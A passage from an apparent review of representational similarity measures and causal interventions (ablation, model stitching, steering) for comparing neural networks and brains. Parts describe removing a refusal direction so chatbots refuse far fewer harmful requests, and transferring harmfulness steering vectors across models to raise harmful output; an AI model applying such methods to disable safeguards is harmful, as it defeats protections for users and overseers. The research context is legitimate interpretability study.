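Researchers could check the assumption, for example by testing whether changes in overall activity affect which face a person reports seeing. That test would give evidence about the readout, which RSA alone cannot provide. Roskies and Grujičić can both be right, because RSA can show that a region separates animals from vehicles, as Roskies's view allows, without showing which property of the activity separates them or whether the brain uses it.

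### Is a human match better evidence of a shared concept?

A match between a model and a person may be better evidence of a shared concept than a match between two models, for two reasons. The person has the concept, so at least one of the two systems does. Brains also differ from artificial networks in their parts and their development, so a quirk of network design is less likely to explain the match.

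If a model's geometry comes from its activations, a match with human judgements of similarity is better evidence of shared concepts than a match with visual cortex. Even in a person who has the concept of a dog, one region of visual cortex may respond mainly to fur, legs and snouts, and a model could match that region just by detecting the same features. Judgements of similarity draw on more of what a person knows.

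The main difficulty is that the model's arrangement and the human one have a common human source, as Ramidi and Scharp point out. A model trained on people's texts, labels or captions would reproduce much of the human arrangement whether it had acquired the concepts or only the statistics of how people sort and describe things. A match therefore does little to show which of these the model has acquired.

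A match with human judgements on a wide range of objects is therefore somewhat better evidence of a shared concept than a match between two models. A match with visual cortex is probably no better than a match with another good vision network, and researchers can measure it less precisely. Neither kind of match requires a shared goal. The people in the scanner were trying to remember which photographs they had seen before, while the networks that matched their brain activity had learned to name objects or predict text.

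## Tests on systems whose differences are known

When researchers compare a network with a brain, they don't know in advance how alike the two are, so they can't check whether the similarity score is right. They can test a similarity index by building networks whose similarities and differences they already know, then seeing whether the index gets them right. Avitan and Golan's test, which hid a source network among twenty candidates, had this design. An index can fail by giving a high score to networks that work differently, or a low score to networks that do the same thing.

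### Networks that rely on a single pixel

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with a simple example in which every object is a point in a plane. One system compares objects by the straight-line distance between their points, and another by the angle between those points as seen from the origin. Suppose birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1). The clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so both systems separate them and the two geometries correlate strongly. If the objects are instead dogs, clustered around (1, 1), and aeroplanes, clustered around (8, 8), the clusters are still far apart but lie in the same direction. The second system hardly separates them, and the correlation is low, although neither system has changed.

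Dujmović and colleagues then did something similar with image networks:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures from ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in one of its late layers.
2. They chose ten positions in the picture frame, one per category, so that the distances between positions closely followed the distances between categories (a rank correlation above 0.9).
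3. They added one pixel to every picture, at the position for its category.
4. They trained a second network on the altered pictures.
5. They showed both networks the same test pictures and computed RSA.

The second network classified the altered pictures perfectly but did no better than chance without the pixel, so it was relying on the pixel alone. The first network did equally well with and without it. Yet on pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or inversely related to the category distances. It was also low on pictures without pixels, wherever the pixels had been placed.

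The score depended on where the pixels were, which it should not have done if the two networks had learned much the same geometry and differed only in the readout.

The next experiment replaced the first network with a monkey's brain. The researchers used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which had looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories. This time the cue was a white patch of five by five pixels, at positions that fitted the distances in the monkeys' recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Taking the patches out of the test pictures, or putting them in unrelated positions before training, brought the score down. (The main comparison used only the 28 distances among eight categories, but Dujmović and colleagues report similar results with all the pictures.)

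These networks are an extreme case of the fur detectors in the opening section. A network that uses only a white patch does not have the concept of a face or a chair in any ordinary sense, yet RSA could not distinguish it from a network that at least uses the object. Someone who thinks matching geometry is what makes concepts the same could fairly reply that the match has to hold for all inputs, and this one disappears without the patch. But no experiment tests all inputs, so this requirement makes the claim much harder to apply.

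The monkey experiment has an obvious weakness as evidence about real studies, because the researchers looked up the geometry they wanted to match and then placed the patches to fit it, which doesn't happen in nature. In their last experiment, they therefore placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, not the brain data. In one arrangement, they put pixels for inanimate things near the top of the picture and pixels for living things near the bottom, with faces close to other faces. The resulting networks matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, and networks with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

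This is more worrying because many real features probably follow the same hierarchy. Dogs look more like cats than like ships in colour, texture and shape, so a network that used only texture might match a brain region that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that such misleading matches are probable, not just possible. But they also say that their results can't show whether such features are behind the matches in existing studies, and their evidence supports only the second statement.

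### Networks that compute two things and mostly show one

The errors in the next experiments arise without anyone planting a cue. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to answer two questions about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether a particular entry was a one, and the hard question was whether the number of ones among four other entries was odd. After training, the network answered both perfectly, including for new lists.

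The two features have the same role in the layer just before the output, where each determines one answer. However, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent. The network does use the hard feature, since pushing its states along that feature's direction reversed the hard answers and left the easy ones unchanged.

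A short calculation shows what this does to RSA. Suppose a network's states vary only with these two features, in perpendicular directions, and the easy one has ten times the variance. Up to a constant factor, the squared distance between the states for two inputs is

$$d^2=10\,e+h$$

where $e$ is 1 if the inputs differ in the easy feature and 0 if they don't, and $h$ is the same for the hard feature. If the features are independent and balanced, these squared distances have a correlation of $10/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.995$ with those of a network that computes only the easy feature. With a network that computes only the hard one, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.10$. Linear CKA gives the same two numbers. The network shares exactly one of its two computations with each of the others, but one pair looks nearly identical and the other nearly unrelated.

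Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They also found that networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. In some comparisons, two networks that had learned the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than either was to a network that had learned only easy ones.

A network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Suppose the feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One network could use a unit for "at least one is on" and a unit for "both are on", and subtract the second unit's output from the first's. Another could add the outputs of a unit for "only the first is on" and a unit for "only the second is on".

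| Inputs | States of network 1 | States of network 2 | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| Only the second on | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Only the first on | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Both on | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No |

The two networks always agree, but the correlation between their distances is −0.79. Network 1 has the same state for the second and third rows, and network 2 has the same state for the first and last. No mapping between the networks' states, however flexible, can recover these missing differences. In the linear networks of Braun, Grant and Saxe, by contrast, a linear map always led from one geometry to the other.

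Other methods also favour the easy feature. Principal components are the directions in which a set of states varies most, and researchers often plot the first two to see how a network organises its inputs. In this network, the plot shows two clean clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. With only the first two components left, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Regression has the same bias because it measures how much variance a model explains.

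The problem also affects some of the ceilings used in brain research. Researchers often treat the agreement between different people's brains as the highest score a model could achieve, as Doerig and colleagues did when they compared their captions with the average response of seven other people. But in the simulations of Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on several easy tasks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another. A model could therefore reach such a ceiling without being able to do the hard task.

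Most of the bias seems to have two causes: networks learn easy features first, and hard features can take several forms that dilute one another. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all its forms, the gap disappeared. Features present in a tenth of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

The bias does not always favour the easy feature. In ordinary convolutional networks that learned to report colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for most of the variance and was the easiest of the three to learn. In ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, shape accounted for most of it, so the index cannot be corrected simply by adjusting for difficulty. One could also argue that the network really does represent one feature more strongly, and that the index correctly measures this difference. Lampinen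 and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, but they object to what people infer from the difference.

### Computing on encrypted states

*Representation biases* also discusses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. For example, a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 uses a secret odd number as its key, say 1,001 (a real one would be far longer). Someone with the key encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a random multiple of 1,001 and a small random even number, and decrypts the result by dividing it by 1,001 and checking whether the remainder is odd.

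A 1 might be encrypted as 37 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 37,044, and another 1 as 52 × 1,001 + 10 + 1 = 52,063. Their sum leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 1,001. This is even, so it decrypts to 0, the right answer to whether exactly one of the two bits is 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 77, which is odd and decrypts to 1, the right answer to whether both are 1. A machine can build any calculation on bits from these two operations, provided it sometimes reduces the small random numbers, which grow at every step.

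The distances between the encrypted numbers don't show which values they stand for. The two numbers above both stand for 1 but are about 15,000 apart, while 37,041 stands for 0 and is three away from the first. If a machine ran a whole program on encrypted numbers, each step would correspond to a step of the ordinary program, but comparing the distances in the two systems should show almost no similarity.

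Nobody expects training to produce a machine that computes under homomorphic encryption. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for speed may be one reason brains and networks develop simpler and more similar states. But the example proves that a system can, in principle, compute systematically with states whose arrangement reveals nothing about the computation.

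### Checking the indices against performance

Researchers have also used known differences to compare the indices. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, one at a time, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they measured how well a simple classifier could still use that layer to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They counted a change as detected once the index measured a greater distance between the damaged layer and the original than between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

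| Index | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA (which largely ignores differences in scale) | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier's accuracy began at 80 per cent, and guessing would give 50, so CKA missed the loss of more than half of the useful information. CKA in effect squares each component's variance, so the largest components dominate the result. This is also why the hard feature was almost invisible above. Projection-weighted CCA was instead too sensitive to the unimportant effects of a random start. It put the seventh layers of two BERT models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

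CKA can also fall because of a change that has no effect on performance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of states, left a share $\rho$ of them in place and moved the others a long way in one direction. They proved that the CKA score between the old and the new arrangement approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{average of the unmoved states}\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length of all states}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

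where all states are centred before the move and $D$ is roughly the number of dimensions that the states occupy. Moving a single state out of 10,000 has the same effect as moving the other 9,999 the opposite way, so $\rho$ is 0.0001. If that state has average length and $D$ is 25, the limit is 0.0005. The two arrangements agree on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000, and CKA treats them as unrelated. (The state has to move very far for this to happen.) If the next layer ignores the direction of the move, the network's output stays exactly the same.

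Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers. They started with an image classifier that was right 85.9 per cent of the time and added a second objective, to reach chosen scores while keeping its old outputs. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent when they made all the layers score as alike, and 85.4 per cent when they made them score as different as possible. They also got the table of scores to form pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree. In the network whose layers scored as alike, training had moved some of the states for one category far away from the rest, much as in the proof, although the objective did not specify this.

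### Later comparisons

These studies looked at a handful of indices. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 of them on six tests, using 14 types of network for images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether networks with more similar states also make more similar predictions. Three check whether an index can sort networks by a known difference, such as whether they were trained on true or random labels. The last checks whether an index gives layers of the same network lower similarity scores the further apart they are. The table gives a few of the results for one language model and one image network.

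| Index | Match with predictions, BERT | Match with predictions, ResNet18 | Sorting by shortcut, BERT | Sorting by shortcut, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Linear prediction | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

The first two columns are rank correlations between networks that differ only in their random starts. In the last two, a score of 1 means the similarity index is always higher for networks from the same group than for networks from different groups. With four groups of five networks, random guessing would give about 0.21.

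The shortcut test in *ReSi* resembles the pixel experiment. It adds an artificial cue to the training data that reveals the label always, sometimes or never, then checks whether an index can sort the networks by how reliable their cue was. For ResNet18, nearly every well-known index did this almost perfectly. This need not contradict Dujmović and colleagues, because the test inputs differed. The cues in *ReSi*'s test inputs were random, so a network that relied on the cue grouped the pictures wrongly and its geometry changed, whereas in the pixel experiment the cue still agreed with the category. The two results suggest that RSA can detect a difference in features if those features vary independently in the test images. With BERT, however, most indices sorted the networks poorly even though the cues were random.

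No index was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Newer work has not found a best index either. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that indices that allow less fitting are better at separating families of models, but this test assumes that models from the same family should be more alike. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) merged several indices into one, which recovered known groupings of models and brain regions better than any single index. However, a match on the merged index doesn't show which property of the states produced it. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduced indices that compare whole networks instead of single layers, tested them on *ReSi* and a second benchmark, and also reported that performance depended heavily on the task.

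### Whether the counterexamples are rare

A defender of these indices can accept all of this and reply that ordinary networks are not built to produce misleading scores. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. There is also evidence that scores follow behaviour in networks nobody has tampered with. Ding and colleagues compared BERT layers that differed in depth and random start, and found rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 between an index's distances and differences in what a classifier could read out. In a more demanding test, they used 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on sentences designed to make crude strategies fail. The distances between their internal states for ordinary sentences predicted these differences moderately well, with correlations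 of 0.46 to 0.57. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested four versions of CKA and reports consistent trends between models' scores and how they behave when they interact.

The indices track behavior less well as the differences between networks get subtler. When Ding and colleagues trained networks from scratch with different random starts, no index had a correlation above 0.24 with performance on unusual inputs, and most correlations were close to zero. Someone who wants to know whether two normal-looking networks will behave alike in a new case is in the same situation.

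*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* offers a theoretical defence as well. It proves that if two systems' states contain exactly the same information about the input, ideal readouts could do any task equally well from either. It also proves that when the overlap is less than perfect, states that are interchangeable for a detailed task, such as naming the breed of a dog, are interchangeable for any coarser task that follows from it, such as telling dogs from cats. But a high RSA score on fifty pictures falls far short of showing that two systems' states contain exactly the same information, and the theorem concerns ideal readouts, not the ones that two actual systems have.

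The appeal to rarity works well against the encryption counterexample and fairly well against the CKA pictures, which took deliberate training. Isolated outliers do occur naturally, however, and Davari and colleagues cite a finding that a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA scores between the later layers of some large networks. The pixels were artificial, but texture and colour occur naturally. The appeal is weakest against the bias towards easy features, which appeared in several kinds of network under ordinary training. Other researchers have since seen this bias in larger models trained on more natural data. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that models and brains converge mainly on the easiest features. This would fit the finding that vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on details.

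Nobody has yet counted how often ordinary networks with similar geometry rely on different features. Researchers could collect many networks that others had trained for ordinary purposes and find out what each one relies on, using pictures that separate shape from texture, colour and background. They could then compute similarity scores on normal photographs and count how many pairs score above some threshold, both among pairs that rely on the same features and among pairs that rely on different ones. If 90 per cent of the pairs with the same features passed, and 30 per cent of the other pairs did too, a score above the threshold would multiply the odds of shared features by three. If only 3 per cent of the other pairs passed, it would multiply them by thirty. *ReSi* makes a similar comparison, but on networks whose differences were planted deliberately.

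When one of the systems is a brain, nobody knows in advance whether the two use the same features. Dujmović and colleagues recommend removing suspected features from the pictures one at a time to see whether the match survives, and using pictures for which rival models predict different geometries. Photographs have too many features to remove them all, but a match that survived the loss of colour, texture and background would be much harder to explain away. To find weakly represented features, Lampinen and colleagues think it is better to start from a full description of what the system can do, and then look for the states behind each ability, than to give every direction in a network's states equal weight. Equal weighting would make weak features visible, but the similarity index would then also count noise, which is all that most directions contain.

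## Interventions that test whether shared structure is used

A similarity index doesn't measure what later layers do with a system's internal states. Researchers can test what those layers do by changing the states and observing the effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, reversed a network's answers to the hard question by shifting its states along one direction.

These interventions change an internal state and leave the input alone. If the output then changes in the expected way, the later layers rely on that state, which is evidence about its functional role. On theories on which a state's use determines its content, it is also evidence about content. To compare two systems, researchers need to find structure that both share and show that changing it has corresponding effects in each, which few experiments do.

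### Removing a direction

Ablation removes something from a network's states to find out what the network can no longer do. For a single direction, the procedure is:

1. Collect the network's states for two kinds of input, such as harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot.
2. Subtract the average state for one kind from the average for the other, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $v$.
3. While the network runs, replace each state $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$. All states now have the same position along $v$, so later layers can't use differences in that direction.
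4. Repeat with random directions, to check that the effect doesn't come from damage in general.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) removed one direction from every layer of nine chatbots that normally refused between 64 and 95 per cent of harmful requests. The chatbots then refused only 19 per cent. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The chatbots therefore rely on this direction, or on something that changes with it, when they refuse.

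A weak effect is harder to interpret. If a network keeps the same information in two places and either copy is enough, removing one copy changes nothing even though the network uses the information. The refusal experiment had a similar problem. The single direction came from one layer and fitted the other layers imperfectly. When Armstrong and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer, refusals fell further, to 8 or 9 per cent.

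### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models use the structure they share. The study covers 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. Most comparisons use only the 14 smaller models.

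| Comparison | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved, and on those that at least 10 solved | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| The same for mathematics alone | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| CKA in layers before and after the "decision" | 0.875 | 0.274 |
| Accuracy of a transferred probe, and of always guessing the commoner outcome | 66% | 62.9% |
| Answers that ablation changed, in a small and a larger test | 1.5% | 5.5% |
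| CKA between untrained models, and between trained ones | 0.864 | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of processing inputs but not a way of reasoning. Some of their results support this better than others.

The models' states were more alike on problems that most of them failed, which is a good reason not to treat a high CKA score as a sign of understanding. Pairs of models also scored higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). But the pattern is clear only for science and misconceptions. The gap was 0.007 for common sense and was reversed for mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. That would fit the contravariance principle, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

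The "decision" is the first layer at which a simple classifier, or probe, can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA appears to drop sharply after this layer, but Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and don't explain how the two figures fit together. Two networks can also have a low CKA score while performing the same computation, as the stretched linear network showed.

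One test for shared information trained a probe on one model's states to predict that model's successes, then used the probe to predict another model's successes. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The advantage appeared in 78 of 91 pairs of models, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it shows very little shared information.

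Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on. In the small test, which used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 per cent of answers changed. Even if they tested all 14 models, there were only 70 answers, so about one changed. The larger test is more useful because it covered eight models with 60 to 100 problems each. Between 3 and 7 per cent of those answers changed. Usama and Chang call the correctness information epiphenomenal, meaning present but with almost no effect.

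This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The ablation removed the directions at only one layer, so other layers may have held copies. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to tell whether 5.5 per cent is small. More importantly, the probe predicts whether an answer will be right, not which answer the model will give. If the directions record how difficult a problem looks, removing them needn't change the answer to a multiplication, even in two models that multiply in exactly the same way. The ablation also left most of the geometry behind the CKA scores in place. It can therefore show that one small part of the shared structure has little effect on the models' answers, but not that the models don't use the rest.

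Untrained models scored higher than trained ones on both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435 for overlap), which is more troubling for anyone who relies on raw scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports an even larger gap in CKA for one pair of models, which fell from 0.81 before training to about 0.01 after. But nearest neighbours in that pair matched better after training (0.18 to 0.30, against 0.05 or 0.06 before), and a few very large activations seem to have distorted CKA.

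Two models may still share something when their similarity score falls with training. Before training, they may agree because both put texts with the same words close together, and after training they may agree less overall but on something more interesting, such as which texts have the same meaning. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to find out what the models agree on.

### Swapping a state between inputs

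Ablation can put a network into states that it would never reach by itself, so a wrong answer may only show that the network is broken. An interchange intervention avoids most of this problem by taking the new state from another input:

1. Run the network on one input, such as a question about the capital of France, and save its state at a chosen layer.
2. Run it on a second input, such as the same question about Poland, and put the saved state in place of the new one.
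3. Let the remaining layers run. If the answer is now "Paris", the state at that layer determines which country the rest of the network answers about.

The test predicts a particular new answer, so damage alone is unlikely to produce a success.

Swapping states between two models also requires a translation. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to turn one language model's state for a question into another model's state for the same question. In three pairs of models, the translated state was closer to the correct state than to the states for 19 other new questions 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated state into a middle layer of the second model while it continued the prompt "Answer:", and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the original question. The control used the state for a different question.

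| From | To | Correct question | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials, so the one success is seven trials out of 30. The two failures show that a translated state can be close to the right one and still not have the right effect. But they may be weak evidence about what Mistral-7B shares with the other models. All 180 runs used translated states, so we don't know whether Mistral-7B would have responded to its own state for the question. If not, the test was unsuitable for that model.

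Even the successful transfers rarely produced the right answer. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. The state for a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle was transferred but not its meaning. On a less sceptical reading, the two models share rough information about the kind of question, which is still much less than sharing the concept of a square.

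### Joining two networks

In model stitching, researchers connect the front of one network to the back of another through a small adapter $S$. The stitched network computes

$$\text{back}_B\big(S(\text{front}_A(x))\big)$$

Both networks stay frozen, and training changes only the adapter that connects the first network's states to the second network's later layers. If the combined network performs well, the first network's states contain the information those layers need.

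Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, stitched together world models by joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another. A world model predicts what a scene will look like after an action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions. The models had the same six-layer design but received their visual input from three different image networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. Li and colleagues then measured how often the planner reached its goal in two simulated navigation tasks.

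| Front | Back | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded about nine times in ten in Wall and always in PointMaze. The MAE model succeeded 56 per cent of the time in Wall. Its back half did almost as well behind SigLIP's front half as behind its own, but its front half did not work with the back half of either other model. In most tasks the MAE model's geometry had grown more like the DINOv2 model's during training, but this did not make their halves interchangeable.

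Stitching can also succeed between networks with different geometries. The previous section described two networks that report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Their geometries are very different, yet a simple linear adapter can join them. It turns each state $(a,b)$ of network 1 into $(a-b,\,0)$, and network 2 adds the two numbers and produces the right answer every time. Stitching tests whether the information needed for the task gets across, even if other distinctions are lost.

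A flexible adapter can also do part of the computation itself. If the front network merely passed on the two inputs, a linear adapter would fail, because no linear combination of them gives the answer. An adapter with a hidden layer could learn to calculate the answer, and the stitched network would work even though the front network had computed nothing. Li and colleagues used two-layer adapters. The failures in Wall show that these adapters couldn't make up for everything, but a stitched model with an untrained front half would be the right control for measuring how much they contributed.

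A stricter method trains the adapter to reproduce the second network's states rather than to do well at the task. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with linear maps (plus a shift) between small and large models of the same family. They measured each model's error in predicting the next word. GPT-2 small scored 3.07, GPT-2 medium scored 2.77, and a network joining the small model's early layers to the medium model's later layers scored 3.08. The larger model's later layers could use the smaller model's states, but they couldn't add what the smaller model had missed. The fit was worse for two Gemma models, where the stitched network scored 3.28 and the originals 2.52 and 2.36.

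Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, stitched models together by passing one model's final states through another's output layer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 of 100 test questions correctly by itself and 68 through the output layer of Llama3-8B. Llama answered 58 correctly by itself and 48 through Qwen's output layer. These results show that the two models' final states encode the next word in compatible ways, but they don't show shared reasoning, because Qwen had already done the reasoning before its states reached Llama's output layer. Among 34 pairs of models, the quality of the generated text depended heavily on whether the models divide text into the same pieces ($r=0.898$).

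The evidence conflicts about where in a network this compatibility arises. Gorbett and Jana found that linear maps worked only in the last one or two layers, where Usama and Chang's work suggests there should be the least agreement. Part of the conflict may come from the measures, since a linear map corrects for stretching and CKA doesn't. But that can't explain why Gorbett and Jana found so little compatibility in the middle layers, where Chen and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues used linear maps successfully.

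### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Adding a direction to a network's states, instead of removing it, can also change what the network does. Researchers call this steering. It becomes a test of shared structure if a direction from one model also steers another. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, proceeded as follows:

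1. They gave the source model pairs of contrasting texts, such as instructions to pretend to be happy or sad, and used the differences between its states to find a steering vector.
2. They ran the source and target models on the same texts and found the matrix that best turned the source's states into the target's.
3. They multiplied the steering vector by this matrix.
4. They added the result to the target's states while it wrote, and scored the text.

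Huang and colleagues tested 11 concepts with three models. Without steering, Llama2 scored 5.56 out of 10 for happiness. Its own steering vector raised this to 8.52, and a vector mapped from Qwen2 raised it to 9.16. For fear, Qwen2 rose from 3.20 to 6.26 with its own vector and to 9.20 with one mapped from Llama3.1. Huang and colleagues count only 4 failures in 216 cases, but in their main results, 10 of the 108 scores for mapped vectors are worse than the scores without steering. That is still a high rate of success. Mapping the vectors with random matrices didn't work.

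There is a problem with this design, however. Huang and colleagues fitted the matrix on the same texts that defined the vector. Write $X_S$ and $X_T$ for the two models' states and $c$ for the weights that turn states into an average difference, so that the models' own vectors are $cX_S$ and $cX_T$. If the matrix $T$ fits exactly, then

$$(cX_S)\,T=c\,(X_ST)=cX_T$$

and the mapped vector is simply the target's own vector. With fewer texts than units, an exact fit is almost always possible, even if the source's states are random numbers. The layers of these models have thousands of units, so some of the successes may show only that the target can steer itself. Using a random matrix doesn't rule this out, because the matrix is what carries the target's vector.

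Huang and colleagues also fitted the matrix on texts about a different concept, which removes the problem. The effects were weaker. Llama2's happiness score rose only to 6.34 with the vector from Qwen2, and its fear score fell slightly. But vectors for harmfulness still worked. The three models wrote harmful text in 0 to 4 per cent of cases without steering, and in 32 to 94 per cent with a mapped vector. This is much better evidence that the models share some structure and use it in similar ways.

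Armstrong and colleagues studied more systematically how the texts used to fit the map affect the results, with refusal directions in 11 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They measured recovery, the mapped direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. For example, a model might normally refuse no harmless requests, but refuse 80 per cent of them with its own direction added and 43 per cent with the mapped direction added. Recovery would then be 54 per cent.

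| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery when adding the direction | Recovery when removing it |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| Ordinary questions, plus harmful and harmless requests from other collections | 88% | 78% |
| Ordinary questions, plus requests like those that defined the direction | 102% | 82% |
| Ordinary questions, with a random source direction | 0% | 2% |

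Data that never vary along a direction can't determine where a map should send that direction, which is why mathematics problems were useless for fitting the map. Armstrong and colleagues prove a version of this and use it to explain why earlier maps between models failed on new subjects.

The 102 per cent is limited evidence of shared structure. A map fitted on harmful and harmless requests will send the difference between them in one model to the difference in the other, provided both models distinguish the two kinds of request, so the result supports the claim of "same information". The 54 per cent is better evidence of shared structure, because ordinary questions provide little information about how to map harmful requests, and random directions recovered nothing.

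Other researchers have transferred directions from small models to larger ones in the same family. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, took a direction that makes a small Qwen3 model check its work less often and mapped it into larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction shortened the larger models' reasoning on mathematics problems by 30 to 35 per cent, with its strength tuned for each model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same method for other behaviours, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports transfer within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. Models in one family usually have similar training data, so these results are less surprising than transfer between families. Chen and colleagues found that even within a family, directions for switching to another language worked well for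 some languages and hardly at all for others.

There are also clear failures:

- *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) took six directions for habits of reasoning from one model with 7 billion parameters to another of the same size. Four of them had no detectable relation to the matching habit in the second model, and steering with the four main directions had no consistent effect at any of nine strengths.
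- *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour between four families. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it changed behaviour, but random directions did so about as much.
- In a study by Agarwal that *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses, mapped directions succeeded in 71.0 per cent of cases and the target's own in 68.0 per cent. The baseline was 65.7 per cent, so neither kind of direction achieved much.

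Poorly chosen fitting texts may explain some of these failures, but nobody has repeated the experiments with better ones.

Even within one model, geometry only weakly predicts causal effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared the angles between steering vectors for different behaviours with how much steering towards one behaviour changed another. Across 1,176 measurements in four models, similar vectors tended to push behaviour in the same direction, with a rank correlation of 0.29, but their degree of alignment barely predicted the size of the effect (0.04).

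### What a successful transfer leaves open

A direction can have the same effect in two models and still represent different things. Suppose that in one model it represents that a request is harmful, and in the other that the reply should be a refusal. Adding either would make the model refuse. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could use requests that a model refuses for harmless reasons, such as a question about a document it hasn't received. If only the second model's states for these requests lie far along the direction, the two directions have different contents. (Steering can also reverse a model's choices on questions about values, as *GYROval* (2026) reports, but that alone doesn't reveal a goal.)

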